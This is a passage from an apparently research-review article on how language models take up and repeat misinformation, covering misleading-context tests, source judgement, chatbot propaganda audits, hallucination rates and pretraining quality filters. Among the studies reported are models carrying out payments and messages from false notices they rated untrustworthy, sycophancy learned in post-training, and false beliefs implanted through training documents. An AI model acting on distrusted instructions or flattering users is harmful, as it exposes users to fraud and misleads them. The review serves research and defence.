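| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Misleading text affected well-connected facts less in all four models, though the effect was still considerable. The losses were much smaller than in the pilot, so the type and amount of misleading text matter a great deal. Larger Qwen2.5 models showed the same gap between the two groups. The study can't fully establish that the connections themselves protect a fact, because famous people and events probably have better-known neighbours and also appear more often in training text.

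If connections to other facts do protect a fact, it should be harder to convince a model that the moon landings were faked than that an obscure cure works, because the moon landings are connected to many more facts.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues also tried to make newly learned facts more robust. They taught Qwen2.5 100 facts it hadn't known, then trained it to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text preceded the question. The model's accuracy was 93.0% without pressure and 60.6% with it, compared with 33.4% under pressure for the better of two ordinary training methods. The pressure tests contained only misleading text, so they measured only the misled rate. A model trained to keep its answer regardless of the surrounding text might also ignore true corrections, and the researchers acknowledge that the method could entrench errors.

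### Judging documents by their source

Models increasingly read web pages before they answer, so they need to judge sources as well as arguments. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured this kind of media literacy with invented subjects, such as fictional government agencies. GPT-4o wrote documents about these subjects in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. Each document carried a matching web address, and the prompt told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

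The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should decline to answer. In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one disagree, and the model should follow the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable document. The table gives error rates for 4chan-style documents, with Britannica as the reliable source.

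| Model | Answers from 4chan alone | Fails to give Britannica's answer when the two disagree | Includes 4chan's claim in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

The models could tell the sources apart, since they usually chose Britannica when both were available. They failed mainly when no better source was available, as in a data void. Reasoning helped, but not reliably. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story.

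Using more than one task avoids rewarding excessive caution, since a model that always declined to answer would score perfectly on the first task but fail every question on the second. The documents were synthetic, but the models also made mistakes with real news. On 413 pairs of articles from Reuters and unreliable sites, with one small invented contradiction added to each pair, GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic pairs. The real articles were more alike in style, which probably made the sources harder to distinguish. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

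Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 models choose between conflicting claims when neither is more plausible than the other. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person or thing, first without sources and then with them. If a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.60 when a government agency is named as that table's source, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

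Repetition of a claim could outweigh these preferences, and the researchers distinguished repetition from real agreement between sources. In each case below, a government agency made one claim and social media users made the other.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
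| One table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

A second copy from the same user had nearly as much effect as a copy from a different user. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many people supported it. A network of sites that republish the same article could exploit this if several copies reached a model's prompt.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. After the researchers trained a small Gemma 3 model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and prompted it to consider credibility, the effect of repetition in the government and social media comparison fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. This training changes how a model counts evidence without making it ignore new evidence altogether, so it poses less risk to the corrected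 rate than making the model resist changing its answers in general.

### Trust in news brands

Models also rate particular outlets as more or less credible. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested this in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They gave the models screenshots of news articles in which only the newspaper's name or logo changed, asked whether the newspaper was a credible, trustworthy news source, and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No".

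For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the difference in log-odds ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. If "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers, these values would mean probabilities of 99.8% and 1.0% for "Yes". The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings, but because there were only eight outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.26. The model rated the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, while Media Bias/Fact Check ranks them the other way round.

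Liao and Cao then varied the article's quality. One version cited named people and public records, while another attributed the same facts to anonymous sources in sensational language. The publication's brand affected the score about 1.8 times as much as the article's quality did, and it had the larger effect in five of the seven models tested. A respected newspaper's poorly sourced article still got a positive score, and a tabloid's well-sourced article got a negative one.

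The paper describes this as trusting the masthead over the evidence, but its main question is about the news source. One bad article is weak evidence against the New York Times, so a sensible reader would also give the brand more weight than the article. When the researchers told the models to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, the brand's effect in the conflicting cases fell by 89%. The experiment therefore shows that models have learned outlets' reputations fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that they misuse them.

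### Acting on information the model distrusts

In October 2026, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues tested in *Beyond Belief* whether models avoid acting on information they distrust. They wrote 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or announcements of a changed meeting place, and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to follow the notice, using simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars.

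The models often carried out the request even when they had rated the notice 3 or lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 27% of these cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 63% and Qwen3 14B in 99%. When the models were not asked for a rating, the average rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points, so tests that ask for a judgement first may make models look safer than they are.

The difficulty of the task partly explains this result. Of the notices, 117 concerned schedules, places or procedures, and a model could not check whether an invented organisation had really moved its meeting. Gemini refused every request for passwords or payments but carried out 48% of the requests in these 117 notices.

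The legitimate notices show whether a defence improves a model's judgement or only makes it more reluctant. The table shows the effect of a short warning about misinformation. Its last column gives the share of legitimate requests carried out minus the share of harmful requests carried out, before and after the warning.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out | Difference |
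|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 21 → 25 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 16 → 18 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 1 → 3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 27 → 40 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 60 → 41 points |

The two rates should be read together because the warning can lower both, as it did for Gemini. It stopped Gemini from completing almost half of the legitimate tasks it had managed before, while cutting its harmful actions by three quarters. The difference between the two rates shrank, even though the cut in harmful actions alone looks like the best result in the table. Gemma 2 27B improved the most on this difference.

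Training produced larger gains. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices with refusals and 249 legitimate ones with the correct actions. They tested the models on 204 real attacks taken from fact-checks and fraudulent text messages. When the models rated credibility first, Llama's rate of harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3%, while its completion rate for legitimate requests barely changed, from 97.5% to 96.6%. Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful actions fell from 86.8% to 15.5%, but its completion rate for legitimate requests also fell, from 97.5% to 83.9%.

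The protection was weaker without the rating step. Llama carried out 70.9% of the harmful requests on average, and the results varied widely between training runs. Training and testing also used the same tools, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### How much of this comes from pretraining text

The studies described here test finished models, which differ in corpus, size and post-training at once. None of them varies the share of fringe text in a pretraining corpus and then measures how easily the model changes its answers. Liao and Cao attribute differences in brand trust to the pretraining corpus, because two models of similar size had very different ranges of scores. But those models come from different developers, so the corpus is only one of many possible explanations.

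Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models handle sources badly because their pretraining documents aren't labeled by source, but they didn't test this. Their results also indicate that models learn a good deal about sources anyway and have more trouble using this knowledge when writing an answer than acquiring it.

Fringe text could still make a model easier to persuade by lowering its confidence in the truth. Suppose an argument lowers the log-odds of the true answer by 2. If 30% of the relevant text endorses a falsehood, a model calibrated to its corpus gives the truth a probability of 0.70, or log-odds of 0.85. The argument lowers the log-odds to −1.15, a probability of 0.24, and the model changes its answer. If only 3% of the text endorses the falsehood, the probability of the truth falls from 0.97 to 0.81 and the model keeps its answer. Llama 2's tendency to abandon its less confident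 answers is consistent with this. But real arguments don't all shift the log-odds by the same amount, and a model can also be unsure because it has seen very little text on a subject.

The effect of post-training has better support. Post-training can reward sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts. Sokol and colleagues cite research that found sycophancy widespread in models trained on human ratings, probably because raters preferred agreeable answers. They also note that OpenAI reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Such training may explain why newer models resist emotional pressure better, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of changes in pretraining.

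*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) makes a more direct comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models. Tuning changed which ways of presenting misinformation worked best, and the paper concludes that it causes the tuned models' high susceptibility to false information from users. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so the corpus can't explain the change, though it could still affect how susceptible the base models are. Three of the four base models were already more susceptible when the misinformation came in a separate turn.

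Instruction following is a closely related cause of these failures. Kanaan and colleagues had users forward a notice and ask the model to handle it appropriately, instead of telling it to carry out the notice's request. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their former level. The notices were the same, so much of the original failure came from obeying the user rather than believing the notice.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest causal evidence. As a control, they trained copies of the same two models only on legitimate requests and correct actions. Although this training contained no false notices, it made the models more likely to act on them. Llama's rate of harmful actions rose from 77.5% to 97.2%, and Gemma's from 86.8% to 98.7%. Training a model to be helpful can therefore make it more susceptible to misinformation, even when its pretraining data stays the same.

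A November 2026 study shows that later training can also change how a model treats claims in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept any false fact placed in a special tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model used the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The original Qwen3 8B model did this in 9% of answers to simple questions about facts absent from the training. This rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other false facts, and to 86% with 10,000 facts. In a separate test, the original model went along with the tagged fact in 30% of answers, but it named the prompt as the source in nearly three quarters of those, so much of what looks like gullibility may be a model working from a premise it was given.

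The same study compares these models with others that trained on thousands of documents about one false claim. A user asked each model about the claim, then told it twice that reliable sources said otherwise. Models trained on documents about the claim kept asserting it more often than those that had only seen it in the tag. Slocum and colleagues had also found that many implanted falsehoods survive challenges. So training documents can lower the corrected rate for the claims they cover, at least when the documents are numerous and come late in training.

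It is still unknown whether scattered fringe pages have a similar effect in ordinary pretraining. A suitable experiment would pretrain one model with the fringe text and another without it, then measure both rates in each model before and after identical post-training. The questions should include topics that the fringe text covers and others that it doesn't. The misled rate should rise mainly on the covered topics if fringe text weakens a model's confidence in particular facts, and on both kinds of topics if it makes the model more credulous in general.

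## Audits of public chatbots

Most people use language models through public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Auditors usually test these by asking about known false claims and counting the bad answers.

An audit can show how pretraining affects a chatbot's answers only if it separates that effect from the effects of retrieved pages, post-training and the wording of the question. The simplest first step is to ask the same questions with web search on and off. Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 30 of 100 answers with search on and in 10 of 100 with search off. Retrieved pages would account for the net increase of 20, but the other 10 could still come from pretraining, post-training or the wording. Auditors could measure the effect of wording by comparing neutral with leading questions. To separate pretraining from post-training, they would also need the base model, which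 the companies behind the leading chatbots usually don't release.

### NewsGuard's audits and the Harvard study

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, also runs the best-known series of chatbot audits. It builds its prompts from false claims it has already identified. According to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), NewsGuard entered 57 prompts into ten chatbots and found that they spread Russian disinformation 32% of the time. The claims came from a network of 167 websites that NewsGuard had linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow.

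In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods that could enter training data or chatbots' search results. NewsGuard couldn't tell from the audit whether the repeated claims came from training data or search results, although Common Crawl, a source of training data, has archived tens of thousands of the network's pages.

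*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in a Harvard journal a month later, reported much lower figures. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

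The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. Another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Alyukov and his co-authors also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. But the questions can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 21 false answers were among the 160 given to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate of false answers to those questions would be 13%.

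Scoring may explain some of the rest. According to the Harvard study, NewsGuard grouped answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it as true. NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much this mattered. Companies may also have corrected some answers after the report came out, as Google did after a later audit.

The auditors chose questions likely to elicit propaganda, so neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users get it. If one question in 1,000 concerned a propaganda claim and chatbots got a third of those wrong, about 0.03% of all answers would contain this kind of error.

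### Data voids and the source of false answers

Alyukov and his co-authors attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. NewsGuard's five questions produced 14 of the citations and the five obscure questions produced the other 20, while the three questions about well-known claims produced none in 96 answers. This is fairly good evidence that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly when they can find little else on a subject, although three questions is a small sample for comparison.

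The evidence that data voids also explain the false answers is weaker. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 must have had some other basis. A model that had learned a falsehood in pretraining could repeat it without citing a link, so a count of links can't rule out grooming through training data. The researchers used the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces and did not compare them with versions without search.

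The two explanations also overlap. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) presents NewsGuard's argument that propaganda exploits gaps in online information. Alyukov and his co-authors reply that Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the same subject, so the network doesn't seem to target gaps, though it could still fill them by accident.

Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods on subjects that reputable outlets cover heavily. In June 2025, a false story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran, and chatbots repeated it. Cargolux, the airline involved, replied that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. By then, the Telegraph and News.com.au, which NewsGuard scores at 75 and 100 out of 100, had carried the story.

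### Repeating a claim and failing to debunk it

An audit's headline rate also depends on whether it counts only answers that repeat a falsehood or all answers that fail to reject it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025. The rate was 18% a year earlier, according to the news site The Decoder. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the chatbots debunked the false claim in all other cases, the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65%, which means they failed to reject falsehoods less often.

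A study by Demos, a British think tank, shows a similar gap between the two counts. Nilsson-Julien reported on it for Euronews in July 2026 in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, founded the organisation in 2021. Demos then questioned five models in English, German and French.

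In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or presented the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. They rejected or debunked the claims in 52%.

| Audit | Repeated the claim or treated it as legitimate | Did not debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 18% | 49% |
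| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 35% | 35% |
| Demos, 2026 | 16.6% | 47.5% |

The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits got worse over the year by the first count and better by the second. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling. The second count can also mislead. It would be wrong to call 47.5% of the answers in the Demos study false, since an answer can leave out the sanctions and still be accurate.

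NewsGuard attributes the increase to live web search, which allowed chatbots to answer questions about recent news that they had previously declined. That is plausible, but companies also released new models during the year, so comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of search. The rates for individual chatbots are also imprecise. Mistral's rate of 36.67% is consistent with 11 false answers out of 30, and with so few questions, one answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

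Demos also points to retrieval, as its researchers think technical tricks made the foundation's pages more visible to AI systems. In one answer, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation to support the claim that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to soldiers and shops. OpenAI objected that it had since retired this model, which had been available only to developers.

### Newer tests with recent claims

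In a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, six popular chatbots with web access debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time, on average. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the test, which used 15 stories. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to each chatbot, for 180 answers in total.

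Under the audit's strict scoring, an answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. An audit that counted only unqualified endorsements as failures might have passed this answer.

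The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. A model whose training data ended before a story appeared can't have learned it in pretraining, so the test mainly measures how chatbots search and judge what they find. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled the model, or they may be more common on subjects where good information is scarce.

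The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Summaries and chatbots both use language models, so the way a company builds a product around a model greatly affects how it handles false stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave users useful context and links.

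All of NPR's questions were in English, and models can answer questions about governments differently in other languages. In a separate study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that language had little effect on how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources, which appeared in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each for German and French. Wording had more effect, at least for ChatGPT, which cited these sources nearly three times as often when questions were worded manipulatively as when they were worded neutrally, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

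A chatbot's accuracy may also depend on its developer. In NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing*, Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time. The cause could be Chinese training text, post-training that follows official positions, or both.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a test that comes closer to isolating one cause. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about current false claims just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors over the first five months. It didn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. The 39 errors are entries in a list, and one entry can cover wrong answers from as many as four models.

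Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. For example, three models said an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was real, and all three gave the correct answer after Full Fact published its article. In other cases, Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's fact-checks in their corrected answers. Full Fact chose the Gemini models by version, so the model was nominally the same before and after each correction, and the new article probably caused the change. However, random variation between answers could explain some corrections. Two Gemini models also continued to say that a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real.

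OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer interface instead of the public apps. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said its public app debunked the same claims when Google retested them, but Full Fact's articles were already online by then.

NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others found that models may answer questions about false stories much better when fact-checks of those stories enter their training data. If so, a chatbot's score depends on the amount of both propaganda and rebuttal in its training data.

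### Guessing when a model doesn't know

Models also differ greatly in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October. Gemini 4 Argon scored 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

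A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers. Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 25, about 15 of its 90 answers are wrong, or one in six. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. If it knew 10 of the 100 answers, about seven of its 17 answers would be wrong, or roughly two in five.

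The term "hallucination rate" causes confusion. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a rate of 4.2% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and soon changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 51%, so the two companies must be measuring different things.

Differences in web text are unlikely to explain most of the spread between 4% and 59%, because the rate can change a lot while a model's knowledge stays almost the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, yet Artificial Analysis measured their accuracy at 55% and 56%. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, also without a loss of accuracy, in the results accompanying Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties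 leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The amount of reasoning also seems to matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort with the same training data.

Post-training is a more likely cause. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing, because they give credit for right answers and don't penalize wrong ones. Training a model to do well on such tests tends to make it guess, however clean its pretraining corpus was.

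But the figures don't show how much fringe text contributes, because companies may change their training data at the same time as their post-training. The questions also cover specialised facts that conspiracy sites seldom discuss, so a model could decline to answer a question about an obscure point of law and still repeat a popular myth about vaccines. A low rate can also hide errors that a model learned from its corpus, because the model may decline questions it would have answered wrongly.

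## Quality filters and what they remove

Developers can deal with false text before post-training or search, when they choose which web pages to train on. They do this with quality filters, rules or classifiers that automatically accept or reject pages. These filters discard most of the web. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several of them to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and measured how much was left.

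| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Rule requiring at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Rule against repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
| English-language classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb recipe, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DataComp-LM recipe, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

A recipe that discards 98% of the text may or may not remove most conspiracy theories, depending on what each filter measures.

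### Lists of sites and words

The simplest filter is a list of banned sites. It blocks a listed conspiracy site however well its pages are written, but its coverage is limited. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merged two open lists into one of 2,672 domains classed as fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in 24 snapshots of Common Crawl. Even if every domain in CRED-1 were among them, the list would cover about 0.03% of those sites. Site lists also miss text copied to other domains, and such copies made up most of the Chinese state-coordinated text that researchers found in CulturaX.

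C4's developers also removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). On average, the removed documents were more than three times as long as the rest, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

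Much of what the list removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. Because the list includes the word "sex", it could remove an accurate page about how people catch HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, and keep a page that falsely claims the HPV vaccine causes infertility but contains none of the listed words.

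The word list also removed some varieties of English more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate which variety each document was closest to. They found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model may have classified some pages as African American English because they contained slang or swear words, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers also read some of the removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. These figures describe C4, not FineWeb, whose developers block adult sites by web address.

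### Rules about the form of a page

Text heuristics are simple rules about a text's form. C4's rules drop lines that don't end in punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. The rules for Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, set limits on a page's length, average word length, repetition and symbols. The Gopher rules are still widely used, for instance in RefinedWeb.

Lucy and colleagues tested the Gopher rules, five other quality filters and four language filters. They used each website's "about" page to identify what its owners did and where they were, then ran the filters on another page from the same site. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 40% from online stores, which often list products instead of using full sentences. The rules removed only 19% of pages from legal sites.

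Sites by self-described hypnotherapists were among the least affected, with 16% of pages removed. Such pages aren't necessarily false, but the low figure makes sense because the rules check only form, so full sentences about a treatment pass whether or not it works. The same rules might remove a miracle-cure shop's product listings but keep its articles.

### Perplexity against Wikipedia

CCNet, a 2020 pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl, gives each page a perplexity score, which measures how badly a reference model predicts its text. For a page of N words,

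perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | preceding words)).

If the reference model gives every word on a page a probability of 1/200, the page's perplexity is 200. Lower perplexity means the page reads more like the reference text, which is usually Wikipedia. Developers then keep, for example, the third of pages with the lowest perplexity.

CCNet's reference model predicts each word from only the four words before it, so it can't compare a claim with anything it learned about the subject. A false claim also barely changes a page's perplexity, which is an average over all the words. If the claim makes ten words on a 1,000-word page ten times less probable, the perplexity rises from 200 to about 205.

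In Lucy and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter, which used Wikipedia as its reference, ranked topics much as an English-language detector did, with a correlation of 0.86. Its correlation with a classifier also trained on Wikipedia was only 0.38. Two filters based on Wikipedia can therefore favor different topics, and neither method holds the pages it selects to Wikipedia's sourcing standards.

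### Classifiers trained on chosen pages

For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference text (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) from ordinary Common Crawl pages. OpenAI then sampled the crawled pages by score, so that pages resembling the reference text were more likely to enter the corpus.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what an ideal classifier of this kind computes when it trains on equal amounts of both kinds of text:

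score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)).

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of page x among the reference texts, and p_web(x) is its probability in the crawl. A page three times as probable among the reference texts as in the crawl scores 0.75. Truth affects the score only to the extent that true and false pages differ in wording or subject.

The researchers then trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples. As selection tightened, the models generally got better at ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but often got worse at predicting the reference texts. This happened because pages score higher for being unlike the crawl as well as for being like the reference texts. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity of style or subject.

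The choice of reference texts has changed since GPT-3. DataComp-LM, an open project for comparing training corpora, takes its reference texts from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers, and from answers on a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. A page that explains a conspiracy theory to beginners would resemble both.

FineWeb-Edu's developers instead had Llama 3 70B score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a model of 110 million parameters to imitate those scores, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. The filter usually keeps pages that score 3 or higher. A large model might detect that a lesson is false, but the small one has far less knowledge to draw on. It also processes only 512 tokens at a time, so a false claim far down a long page may not affect the score.

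*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much style affects the scores such classifiers give. A language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose more. The three classifiers scored roughly 5% to 7% of the pages at 2 or below in their original form but accepted the rewritten versions at a cut-off of 3.

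A rewrite can add or drop information despite the instructions, so style may not explain the whole increase. The researchers also didn't specifically choose false pages. But the result implies that someone promoting a fake cure could improve a page's chances of passing the filter by making it sound like an encyclopedia. In the experiment described earlier, Llama 2 favoured facts from formally written biographies, so a filter that selects for formal style may keep the false pages that models are most likely to learn from.

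### The newest open pipelines

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted 8 trillion tokens of web text into 24 topics, then divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. The classifier still ranks pages within a topic in the usual way, but a health page is compared only with other health pages. A classifier that scores science higher than fashion therefore no longer determines how much of each goes into the corpus.

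*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) builds on the same framework. Its developers also use twenty tiers and set how many times the model trains on each. Mistakes at the top of the ranking therefore do more harm than they would with a simple cut-off. The model may train several times on a fluent conspiracy article that scores high, but only once or not at all on a clumsily written rebuttal in a low tier.

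*CuraWeb* (2026) uses a model to score each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any page that falls below the threshold on one or more of them. This step cut the corpus from 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion documents. It is meant to catch logically inconsistent arguments, and it may well remove the more rambling conspiracy pages. A coherent falsehood would still pass on writing, coherence and completeness, and the safety score would stop it only if that score covers misinformation.

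### Tests on unreliable news and harmful text

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether a quality filter screens out unreliable sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, they rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 9,900 articles from news sites rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from sites rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

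The samples were large enough for the test to detect even a small difference. At this sample size, a p-value of 0.085 means that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass the filter differ by only about two percentage points at any cut-off. If a filter keeps a tenth of each, the corpus shrinks tenfold but the proportion of unreliable articles stays the same.

The ratings apply to whole sites, so some of the "unreliable" articles were surely accurate, which would make the groups harder to separate. The sample covered popular news outlets, and forums or sites selling miracle cures might score worse. The classifier is also old. Repeating the test with the filters of FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM would be useful and take little work, since it only requires scoring articles.

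*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured how quality filters treat harmful text, such as hate speech. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences, but 69.3% of those that other methods had flagged as harmful. Harmful and false are different properties, but this is another case where a quality score doesn't track a property developers might hope it covers. Graf and colleagues found that nearly half of the pages with planted comments in their test passed Dolma 3's quality filter.

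### Whose writing passes

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and pronouns held equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. On these features, a long third-person article claiming that someone stole an election would score higher than a personal forum post making or correcting the same claim.

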